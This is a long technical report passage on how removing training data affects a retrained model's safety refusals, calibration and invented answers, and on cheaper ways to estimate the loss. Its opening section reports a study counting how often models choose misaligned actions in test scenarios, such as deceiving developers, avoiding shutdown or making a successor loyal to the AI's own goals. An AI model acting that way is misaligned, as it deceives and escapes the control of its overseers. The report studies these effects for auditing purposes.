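A model's training data also includes descriptions of how AI systems behave, many of them from newspapers, magazines and science fiction. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether these descriptions influence how the model itself behaves in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. They counted how often a model chose the action that people would regard as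 misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

The extra training documents exclude one group of scenarios, so the last column tests whether the effects carry over to new situations. The figures are for models before post-training.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, main scenarios (%) | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
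| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The team removed about 9% of the documents and repeated others to keep the total the same. The removal changed the model's behaviour but barely affected its abilities. After post-training, the model averaged 0.48 on seven general tests, compared with 0.49 for the model trained on ordinary text.

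The effect of a legal removal would be harder to predict, because it would remove documents by owner rather than by subject. Losing novels about murderous robots might improve a model's choices, while losing careful essays about how an assistant should behave might make them worse. The added stories made up only about 1% of the training text, so even a small removal could matter if it included most of the text of one kind. But choosing between two written options is a very simple test, and these models were too weak to be tested on realistic tasks with many steps.

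The effects persisted when the researchers gave all the models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, although it had been more misaligned before post-training, so a developer can't rely on a model's score before post-training to predict how the finished assistant will behave.

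### Repeating post-training on new weights

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of safety training that depends on the pretrained weights. Beam's developers filtered sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, then trained a separate safety model from the pretrained weights and combined it with a more capable model. If they replaced those weights and repeated the safety training with the same examples and settings, the result might differ.

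Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, isolated this effect. They took a one-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, and made six copies. Each copy read another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or harmful scenarios with criticism of unsafe answers. All six then had the same training on example answers, which taught them to refuse, followed by the same training on preferences between answers. This last stage was meant to make them more helpful, but it also made them refuse less. For each model,

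refusals lost = refusal rate before the last stage − refusal rate after it

Before the last stage, the copies trained on safety text and on web pages scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. The last stage then lowered refusals by 32.2 points in the web copy but only 24.0 in the safety copy. The gap was largest on XSTest's unsafe requests, where refusals fell by 51.9 points in the web copy and 35.7 in the safety copy. The result held across three repetitions, with a different training method and in a second model family.

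The study also contains evidence that most removals made for legal reasons would not have this effect. The other four copies, including those trained on mathematics or synthetic educational text, lost about as many refusals as the web copy or only slightly fewer, so swapping one kind of ordinary text for another made little difference. The effect also required the safety text to come last, and it almost vanished when that text made up a few hundredths of a per cent of the earlier training. The developer should therefore find out whether any of the removed data was in the final part of pretraining, where many teams put their best material.

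Changes to the model itself can also affect safety behaviour. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusal to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in three ways. The training method and the network's design both affected how refusal worked internally and how reliably the researchers could adjust it. If a developer updates the design while retraining, as Suno did, an auditor can't attribute a change in refusals to the missing data.

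Differences between models can also stay hidden until someone trains them further. In Maini and colleagues' tests, the models complied with almost no harmful requests right after safety training, whatever their pretraining data. After further training on harmless mathematics, the model with ordinary pretraining complied nearly four times as often, while the models whose pretraining included the safety material complied only slightly more often. A business could expose such a difference by accident when it trains an assistant on its own documents.

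### Contents of a safety re-test

The auditor should mainly compare the finished assistants, using the same prompts and system instructions for both. If customers can fine-tune the model, the auditor should repeat the tests after fine-tuning both versions on harmless data. Comparing refusals before and after each post-training stage would show where a loss arose.

The auditor should record separately whether the model tries to help with dangerous requests and whether its answers would be useful. A retrained model that has lost specialist knowledge might attempt more harmful tasks but fail at them, and a single score for harmful answers would hide that it refuses less often. If the product can search the web, the auditor should also run these tests with search turned on.

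The test also needs harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Suppose the old model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the retrained model refuses 95% and 25%. The retrained model looks safer if only dangerous requests are tested, but it refuses five times as many harmless ones. Maini and colleagues sorted answers to harmless requests into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals, which also shows when a model agrees to help but says nothing useful. They used 300 requests per model. If two models each refuse about 10% of such requests, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly five percentage points, so a larger set would be better.

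Automatic counts of refusals need checking too. Lu and colleagues searched the start of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot", a method that can wrongly count an answer as a refusal if it apologises and then complies. Their results agreed with those of a separate classifier on 97% to 99% of answers. An auditor should repeat this comparison for each model and each language, because a retrained model may word its refusals differently.

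Tests of abusive language should measure both whether the model recognises abuse and whether it produces it, since one can improve while the other gets worse. If the developer has added old books, the auditor should ask the model about the groups those books disparage, using both neutral and leading prompts. If the removed set included much journalism or fiction about AI, the auditor should also test scenarios like those of Tice and colleagues.

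An audit should report all of these results separately for each language. Longpre et al. and Tice et al. worked only with English, so their findings are a poor guide to other languages. In a small language, the developer may also have few safety examples to make up for a loss. Testing can start with a translated English test, but this will miss local insults and coded expressions, so native speakers should write some of the prompts and judge a sample of the answers.

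## Effects on calibration and invented answers

When retraining removes information from a model, its answers to related questions may acknowledge the gap, or they may be invented and sound as confident as correct ones. Invented answers are worse for users, who can't tell that anything is missing. An auditor therefore has to check whether the model's confidence fell on questions it can no longer answer correctly. Theory predicts more invented answers after many removals, but the closest measurements come from models that had the relevant text in their input.

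### Measures of confidence

A model's confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1. Researchers can calculate it from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, ask the model for a percentage, or repeat a question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

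To compute the expected calibration error, an auditor sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and the other two terms are that group's average confidence and accuracy.

The Brier score needs no groups. It compares the confidence c of each answer with y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

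Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better for both calibration error and Brier score, but a model can score well on one and poorly on the other. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has no calibration error but a Brier score of 0.24. Users can't use its confidence to tell good answers from bad ones.

Abstention means answering "I don't know". A model can raise its accuracy on the questions it answers by abstaining on all but the easiest, so an auditor should report the abstention rate alongside that accuracy.

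### A topic that disappears in the average

Suppose a developer removes most of its documents on one topic. A test has 100 questions on that topic and 900 on others.

| Questions | Old confidence | Old accuracy | Old gap | Retrained confidence | Retrained accuracy | Retrained gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on the removed topic | 80% | 78% | 2 | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| 900 on other topics | | | 2 | | | 2 |
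| All 1,000 | | | 2 | | | 3.4 |

On the removed topic, the retrained model's confidence fell by 6 points and its accuracy by 20, so the gap between them grew from 2 points to 16. Only 100 of the 1,000 questions covered that topic, so the overall gap grew only from 2 points to (100 · 16 + 900 · 2)/1,000 = 3.4, an increase an auditor could easily dismiss.

The average can even improve. Suppose both models are 2 points underconfident on the other 900 questions, and the auditor puts all the answers in one group. Overconfidence on the removed topic offsets underconfidence elsewhere, and the overall error falls from 1.6 points to 0.2. An auditor should therefore calculate the error separately for each slice. With 100 questions, chance can move the measured accuracy by about 10 points either way, so a 16-point gap is probably real but an 8-point gap might not be.

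The Brier score on the removed topic rises from 0.172 to 0.269, assuming each model has the same confidence in all its answers. Only about a quarter of that increase comes from worse calibration. The rest comes from lower accuracy and would remain even if the retrained model had lowered its confidence to exactly 58%.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links the rate at which a pretrained model invents facts to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The result concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, rather than facts that can be worked out from a rule, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523.

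The proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose 20% of the documents in a large random sample state a fact found nowhere else in the sample. The next document from the same source then has about a 20% chance of stating a fact not in the sample. A model trained on the sample that imitates the source well will therefore produce new statements about 20% of the time. Nearly all of them will be false, because the sample doesn't show which new statements are true, and plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths (there are 364 wrong dates for each person's birthday, for example).

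In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

invented share ≥ M − C − 300 · T/W − 7/√n

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, the number of documents. T is the number of true facts and W is the number of plausible false ones, so the third term is usually tiny. With a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points.

C measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model writes statements with how often they occur in real text. This differs from the calibration error above. A model with a low C has to invent facts because it imitates its source closely.

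The bound depends on several conditions:

- The training documents are independent samples from one unchanging source.
- Each document states at most one fact, and none contains an error.
- Plausible falsehoods far outnumber true facts.
- Once the model has seen its training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency.
- The model writes freely, without a question to answer.

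Real training data breaks some of these conditions. Kalai and Vempala argue that errors in the data or unfamiliar questions would only lead to more invented answers. They also prove a version that applies separately to each type of fact, such as article references or social media posts, which suits an audit that examines each slice of the data separately.

### How a removal changes the share

Kalai and Vempala don't discuss removing data, but their formula can be applied to it. Suppose a collection has a million documents, each stating one fact, and a publisher withdraws 200,000 of them. This leaves only one document for each of 100,000 facts that had appeared twice. The other 100,000 withdrawn documents state common facts that still appear many times.

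| Facts that appear | Documents before | Documents after |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Twice | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Many times | 600,000 | 500,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Once-seen share | 10% | 25% |

The once-seen share rises because 100,000 facts have moved from the second row to the first and the total has shrunk. If C is zero, the minimum rate of invented answers rises from about 10% to about 25%.

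A random removal of the same size would do less harm. A document whose fact appears twice becomes the only source if its partner disappears, which happens with probability r when a fraction r of the documents is removed. A document whose fact appears three times has to lose both partners, which has a probability of r². So

new share = s₁ + r · s₂ + r² · s₃ + …

where s₁ is the share of documents whose fact appears once, s₂ the share whose fact appears twice, and so on. Removing 20% at random would raise the share in this example from 10% to 16%, and removing 8% would raise it to 12.4%.

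The share can also fall when the damage is worse. If the publisher had owned all 100,000 documents with once-seen facts, withdrawing them would have reduced the share to zero, even though the model would have lost all those facts. The formula assumes the remaining text is a fair sample of what the model should write about, but users will keep asking about the missing facts. The bound also doesn't account for a fact that drops from twelve documents to two, even though accuracy usually falls as the number of documents falls. An auditor should therefore count the facts that have disappeared and those with few documents left, as well as those that now appear once.

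None of this predicts the 16-point gap in the worked example. A retrained model could answer fewer questions correctly, make up more facts in free-form writing, and still give confidence estimates that match its lower accuracy when someone asks it a question.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". The minimum error rate is again close to the share of training examples whose question appears only once with a real answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But this version has a large correction for sample size, half a percentage point for a billion examples and 12 points for a million, so the bound is not very informative for a narrow slice of the data.

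Models don't have to invent answers, since a system that answers only from a fixed list of facts, and otherwise says "I don't know", never invents anything. Kalai and colleagues argue that so many models still guess because of how developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know".

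After a removal, a developer will probably want the retrained model to match the old one's scores. Training it to guess would recover a few points on the missing topic and hide part of the loss.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 70%, a wrong answer loses 2.33 points. If each model in the worked example has its average confidence on every question, both answer all 100 questions on the removed topic. The old model scores 78 − 22 · 2.33, or about 27 points, and the retrained model scores 58 − 42 · 2.33, or about −40. The retrained model would have scored 0 by abstaining on every question, but it answered because its confidence was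 74%.

Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models that earned a moderate reward for "I don't know" in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own attempts. These models, particularly the larger ones, gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

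### Tests of the relation

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the once-seen share directly. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented records rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the share of invented records could stay well below the once-seen share without contradicting the bound.

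Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, varying the share that appeared only once from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models invented less when this share was lower. The strength of the relation differed between models and datasets, so they advise against using it to calculate exact rates. An auditor can use the share to rank slices of training data by risk, but not to predict how much removing a slice will increase invention.

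Repeating some of the text also changed the results. When the researchers repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training, one model's invention rate fell by about 40%, because it became overconfident about facts it had seen and strayed from them less often. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased invention, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. A developer who repeats the remaining text more often after a removal could therefore increase or reduce invention.

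Evidence from larger models is only correlational. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports that models invent authors less often for papers with more citations, across models and disciplines. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) describes a similar pattern for GPT-4.1 in computer science, where the model reproduced references almost word for word once a paper had about 1,000 citations. The format required in that study did not allow "I don't know", so it measures what the model invents when it has to answer. Both results suggest that models invent gradually less as the number of copies of a fact rises well beyond two. The bound neither predicts nor rules out this decline.

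### Objections to the bound

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that without the condition on equal expected frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough. They prove related bounds that don't need the condition. In their account, the important quantity is the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If a model keeps producing new statements, neither making it less calibrated nor adding training data will stop it from inventing facts.

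The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is harder to defend. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note that scientific knowledge makes some unseen claims far more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and DNA sequence changes with particular effects. Models whose training data had a higher once-seen share made more correct discoveries, which the team checked against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In their theory, if half of the plausible candidates are true, a model makes one discovery for every plausible but false claim it invents.

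A retrained model might likewise infer some of the removed chemistry from the papers that remain, but it can't infer a village councillor's birthday. The bound is therefore a better guide to names, dates and local events than to subjects whose facts follow strong patterns.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a medical concept was in the test dataset and how often models invented a code for it. This is weak evidence against the theory that models invent more answers about things that are rare in their training data, because a concept that is rare in the test dataset may be common in the training data.

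### Measured effects of post-training

GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, according to OpenAI's 2023 results, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) cites evidence that rewarding models only for right answers worsens their calibration and makes them invent more answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the damage to developers optimising accuracy without measuring calibration.

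Training on example answers has less predictable effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares calibration before and after such training for 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure. Calibration improved in 104 of them, and 47 of those improvements were statistically significant. The results also depended on how many times the model went through the examples. A developer who repeats the old post-training on new weights can't assume the old calibration will return.

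*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why pretrained models are often well calibrated about the meaning of their answers. The theory applies to questions that resemble the training data. Questions about a removed topic may no longer resemble it, so the theory may not apply to the questions an auditor most needs to check.

### Measured effects of changing the training data

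Calibration can change even when the data compliance gap is near zero. In the opt-out experiment, even the small drop in accuracy on *New York Times* facts would have changed calibration unless the model's confidence fell by the same amount.

*The Magic Correlations* compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb, a less selective web collection, and measured the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across tests. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation for models with 240 million parameters was 0.68 with RefinedWeb and −0.12 with FineWeb-Edu, although FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy by 5 points. With one billion parameters, FineWeb-Edu slightly improved the correlation but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The correlations are unstable because there were only four such tests, and they don't measure calibration error. Still,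 the results suggest that a small trial model may not reliably predict how a removal will affect a large model's confidence.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a removal study with calibration figures. The researchers replaced most names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders, then trained otherwise matching models with and without the change. On a test of simple facts, the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 33.8% to 3.7%. When given a passage containing the relevant information, the models trained with placeholders were better calibrated.

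| Training tokens | Calibration error, with names | Calibration error, without names | Brier score, with names | Brier score, without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.214 | 0.187 |
| 10 billion | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.205 | 0.179 |
| 20 billion | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.198 | 0.171 |

The models without names also abstained more when they had to rely on search results. On one set of questions, they abstained 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the ordinary models. So losing knowledge doesn't have to damage calibration, at least when a model can read the answer.

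These results may not carry over to a chatbot answering from memory. Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions, so the models never had to respond to a familiar name without having the relevant facts. A legally required removal would leave many names in the remaining training data. A model might still have learned from other sites that someone is a novelist, and use that to invent a convincing list of books.

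### Questions about things a model never learned

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates instead of abstaining.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, so no training document can have explained them. The models behaved much as they did with rare concepts, which earlier studies had found models often make things up about. If models treat a removed topic the same way, many will answer when they should abstain. But a removed topic usually leaves traces in other documents, and these could either help a model recognise the limits of its knowledge or make its invented answers more believable. To find out which, an auditor would have to ask the old and retrained models the same questions about the topic, with search turned off and "I don't know" allowed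 as an answer.

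## Estimating the loss without a full retraining

Developers can only compare how an old and a retrained model answer the same questions after retraining, but they usually have to choose between settling, buying a licence and retraining before then. A court deciding whether deleting a model is proportionate needs an estimate just as early. Several experiments that are cheaper than a full retraining can provide one. They work best for broad skills and worst for rare facts, which removal probably damages most.

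### Small training runs

The most direct substitute is an ablation with two small models, one trained on the full collection and the other on the collection without the removed set. Repeating both runs with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the text, shows how much the scores vary by chance.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small training runs predict the results of larger ones. The team trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. Some of the collections were versions of Dolma, an open collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, with the code, the code and mathematics, or the Reddit posts removed. For every pair of collections, the team checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-parameter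 model. At 150 million parameters, it did about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each 150-million-parameter run took about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run.

A developer can also train models of several sizes and extrapolate. The usual method fits two curves for each collection:

prediction error = A / C^α + E

score = a / (1 + e^(−k · (prediction error − L₀))) + b

C is compute, and the other letters are fitted constants. In the first formula, the error falls towards a floor, E, as compute grows. The second converts the error into a test score along an S-shaped curve. The estimated loss is the gap between the two collections' predicted scores at the planned model's size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none was a more efficient way to pick the better collection than a comparison at a single size.

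It is easier to tell which of two collections produces the better model than to measure the difference, but a developer can usually guess that the full collection is better and wants to know by how much. The scores of billion-parameter models that differed only in their seeds had a standard deviation of up to 2 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one run on each collection gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and comparing three runs on each gives about 3. At the illustrative slope of 15, removing 8% of the documents lowers the score by half a point. Reducing the margin of error to half a point would take about 120 runs on each collection, or about eight if the standard deviation were also half a point.

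Some tests also need far more compute than others. Small models ranked the collections reliably on MMLU and ARC, but HellaSwag, where licensed-only models lost the most, required larger ones. Social IQA was hard to predict at every size. Small models solve almost no programming problems, so ranking the collections by accuracy on those tests worked little better than chance. Ranking them by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer was about 80% right. The same change did not help with mathematics problems, so small runs would be a poor guide to what a model loses when a mathematics publisher's data is removed.

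The method's great advantage is that it needs little compute. Training six one-billion-parameter models, three on each collection, would take about 0.05% of the compute that went into the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. But predicting results for a model like Apertus from one of those runs means extrapolating to about 11,000 times as much compute. *DataDecide* covered a range that wide only by starting from models with about 10 million parameters, and it never tested a prediction for a model with more than a billion.

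Small models also learn few rare facts, with or without the removed set, so the estimated loss on those facts will be too low. Document counts are a better guide to that loss. For broader skills, a developer may not need to train anything at first, because the team released its matched models, trained with and without Reddit or code, and anyone can run a new test on them.

### Restoring the data at the end of training

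A developer that already has a model trained without the removed set can add the documents back for the last part of training, as Fan and colleagues did with medical sites. In their experiments, this final stage took 6% to 10% of the training run.

The old model can't be the starting point because it was trained on the documents. If the developer has no model trained without them, it has to train one, which takes most of the computation of a full retraining unless a smaller model is enough.

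This method can understate a loss because the model trains on the documents only briefly. In Fan's long run, the final stage included only about 2% of the restored medical text, so the model could not learn facts that appear only in the rest. The learning rate is also usually falling by then. In a full run, the model would also have had time to use what it learned from the medical text when training on other documents.

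The late timing can also exaggerate the effect, particularly if the text resembles the test. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on equal parts web text and Reddit posts, lowering the learning rate to zero. They repeated this with posts that an AI model had rewritten as exam questions. The rewriting raised the MMLU score from 62% to 66% and the average on nine other multiple-choice tests from 74% to 76%. The questions came from the same posts, so much of the gain probably reflects practice with the format. A publisher of exam papers could therefore look more valuable in such a test than a publisher of textbooks that cover the same facts.

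### Influence estimates

Influence estimates use the record of the original training run instead of a new one. They ask how much each training step on a document reduced the model's error on a test question. In the notation of the training formula, where g is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is the step size, a simple version is

predicted rise in error on question q without document x ≈ Σ η · g(q, w(t)) · g(x, w(t))

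The sum covers the steps at which the training program used document x. If the two directions are similar, training on the document also reduced the error on the question, and the sum is positive. In practice, the developer calculates the sum over a few saved versions of the weights and adds up the results for the removed documents.

Calculating one of these directions takes about as much compute as training on the document once. If the removed set made up 8% of the text, using three saved versions of the model would take about a quarter of the original training compute, so a developer would probably score only a sample.

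The formula assumes that the rest of the training run would have stayed the same. Suppose two articles state the same fact, and the model learned it from the first. The formula predicts a large loss if the first article is removed, even though the model would have learned the fact from the second. For skills, the formula can instead underestimate the loss. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, accept that such methods can find the documents behind memorised facts, but argue that an ability such as solving mathematical problems can depend on a whole group of related documents. Adding up the documents' separate effects may therefore miss their combined effect.

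A change in prediction error also doesn't correspond directly to a change in score. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.40 and the best wrong answer 0.38. If removing training data swaps these probabilities, the error on the right answer, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability, rises by only 0.05, but the model now gets the question wrong. If the right answer's probability on another question falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the error rises by 0.41, about eight times as much, but the model still gets the question right. Influence estimates are therefore more useful for choosing questions to test than for predicting how many the retrained model will get wrong.

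### Unlearning one source at a time

Zhao, Du and colleagues used unlearning as a substitute for retraining. They made Llama 2 7B forget one dataset at a time, from whole sources such as Wikipedia to single programming languages and 17 kinds of algorithm. For each of the 48 datasets, they sampled about 2,000 documents and reversed the usual training step, so that the model became worse at predicting them. Whenever its predictions for other text also got worse, they trained it normally on a fresh sample of that text until it recovered. They stopped when the model predicted the documents as poorly as the original model predicted the same text cut into pieces and shuffled.

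The table gives some of the resulting scores. RACE tests reading comprehension, TyDiQA tests question answering in several languages, and LongBench tests how well models handle long texts.

| Source unlearned | RACE (middle school) | TyDiQA | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 23.7 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 30.1 |
| Books | 25.1 | 16.4 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 29.0 |
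| Wikipedia | 26.6 | 7.1 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 15.2 | 25.5 |
| GitHub | 31.3 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 1.2 | 26.2 |
| Stack Exchange | 41.4 | 21.9 | 13.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
| arXiv papers | 33.5 | 24.3 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 30.2 |
| HTML | 33.2 | 25.7 | 14.7 | 0.8 | 14.6 | 31.1 |

The study links books to reading and general knowledge, Wikipedia to multilingual ability, and code (particularly algorithms) to mathematics and programming. Forgetting code also made the model worse at understanding ordinary text. Forgetting books had the broadest effect, lowering 16 abilities by more than the average. Forgetting code slightly improved the safety score, but that score came from a single test of truthfulness.

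Some of these losses look like side effects of the unlearning. MBPP and HumanEval both consist of short Python programming problems. After unlearning HTML, the model failed almost every MBPP problem but did slightly better on HumanEval. After unlearning GitHub, it showed nearly the opposite pattern. A model that could no longer program should fail both tests, so the unlearning may have disrupted how the model formats its answers to one of them.

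The method was also less precise than the researchers suggest. When they made the model forget mathematics articles from Wikipedia, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on mathematics rose from 5.6 to 28.1, as intended. But perplexity also rose by 12% on history and 15% on psychology, two subjects they describe as unaffected.

They also did not check their results against a retrained model, and later retraining experiments contradict at least one of the pairings. Forgetting GitHub lowered the score on arithmetic word problems by nearly four points, but mathematics scores rose when Zhao, Fang and colleagues removed standalone programs in 2026 and trained from scratch. The two teams removed different kinds of code, which may explain part of the conflict. The size of the effects is also doubtful. Forgetting books cut the RACE score by 38%, but when Longpre and colleagues removed books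 from the Pile and retrained, question answering got only 2.7% worse. The tests and models differ, but such a large gap suggests that unlearning exaggerates the loss.

### How unlearned models differ from retrained ones

A good substitute for a retrained model should lose what the original model learned from the removed documents and keep the rest. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* that common unlearning methods don't do this. Their benchmark, CoTaEval, tests ways to stop a model from reproducing particular texts. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on CNN articles so that it memorised them, then applied eight methods to a list of blocked articles.

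The second column gives the percentage of comparisons in which a method's output resembled the blocked article less than another method's did. The last two columns give scores on factual questions about the blocked articles and about other news articles.

| Method | Less copying | MMLU | Facts in blocked articles | Facts in other articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 35.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
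| Instruction to respect copyright | 54.1 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| Random noise in word choice | 28.9 | 14.7 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Blocking exact matches | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| Steering away from the blocked text | 41.7 | 35.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| Unlearning: gradient ascent | 30.3 | 27.9 | 26.9 | 25.8 |
| Unlearning: gradient difference | 64.1 | 15.8 | 16.9 | 16.2 |
| Unlearning: KL minimisation | 61.4 | 17.6 | 16.9 | 15.9 |
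| Unlearning: preference optimisation | 66.2 | 33.1 | 28.3 | 24.7 |

No method did well on every measure. Blocking exact matches let through copies with a misspelling or an extra space. Steering kept the facts in the ordinary test but nearly halved the model's speed. When the system found the blocked article and steered away from it, the score for that article's facts fell to 5.7. Three of the four unlearning methods reduced copying the most, but they also removed much of the model's knowledge.

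Wei's team counts lost facts as a failure because copyright doesn't protect facts, but an accurate estimate of retraining would include some loss of facts from the blocked articles. A model retrained without those articles should do about as well as before on the others, yet all four unlearning methods lost more points on the others (last column) than on the blocked articles. Two of the methods also pushed the MMLU score well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the models had stopped answering in the expected form. An auditor relying on these models would expect a broad decline instead of the uneven one that retraining is likely to cause.

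Better methods might reduce this damage, but *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies a limit for models trained in stages, as chatbots normally are. It argues that no unlearning method can do more than two of three things at once: match the result of retraining, work without knowing the order in which the model learned, and use only the documents that the model should forget. A developer is better placed than an outside auditor because it knows the training order and still has the rest of the training text. However, methods that use this text generally need more of it as it becomes more varied, which makes them expensive for a general-purpose model.

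### Whether matching outputs amounts to compliance

Even a perfect imitation of a retrained model might not satisfy a court. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "output equivalence" for an assumption they find in much of the engineering literature: if a model behaves as though it had never learned from the disputed data, the law should treat it as compliant. They grant unlearning its best case, in which

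P_edited(y | x) = P_retrained(y | x)

for every prompt x and every answer y, and argue that the developer would still be liable. In their view, the infringement was complete once the developer had copied the works and trained on them, and the weights can remain an unlawful copy even if the outputs look clean. Licences and website terms may forbid the use separately. The developer also keeps the money it saved on licences and its head start over competitors.

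The argument assumes that unauthorised training infringes copyright, which courts have not settled. Utsunomiya and colleagues reject the fair use defence because chatbots compete with their sources, whereas the search index in the *Google Books* case led readers to its sources. The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS somewhat supports their position, but in 2025 two US judges ruled for developers on training itself.

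Their point about completed acts also applies to retraining, which can't undo the original copying. The claim that the weights remain a copy is harder to defend in their best case, because no prompt could extract more from the edited model than from a retrained one. The head-start argument is stronger and resembles the FTC's reason for ordering companies to delete models as well as data.

A court could still accept a sufficiently accurate unlearned model as an estimate of the loss, even if it refuses to let the developer sell the model. If two models give every answer with the same probability, their expected test scores are the same, whatever the legal status of their weights.

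The paper itself proposes saving the weights frequently during training. If a source turns out to be unlawful, the developer goes back to the last version saved before training on it and continues with clean text. If the source first appeared after 80% of the run, the developer repeats only the last fifth and gets a real replacement model instead of an estimate. But if the source was shuffled into the whole collection, the last clean version may date from the first few minutes of training.

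### Models with removable parts

Another approach is to keep each owner's data in a separate part of the model from the start. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token through a few of several parallel modules, called experts. Shi and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. They then trained a new expert on each of seven other datasets, for 50 billion tokens each, while keeping the public model's weights fixed. This taught each expert to work with the public model without seeing anyone else's data. The seven datasets, which included news, creative writing and Reddit posts, stood in for material that owners might keep private or withdraw.

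To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and the matching router entry, with no further training. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news articles but hardly changed its scores on unrelated tasks.

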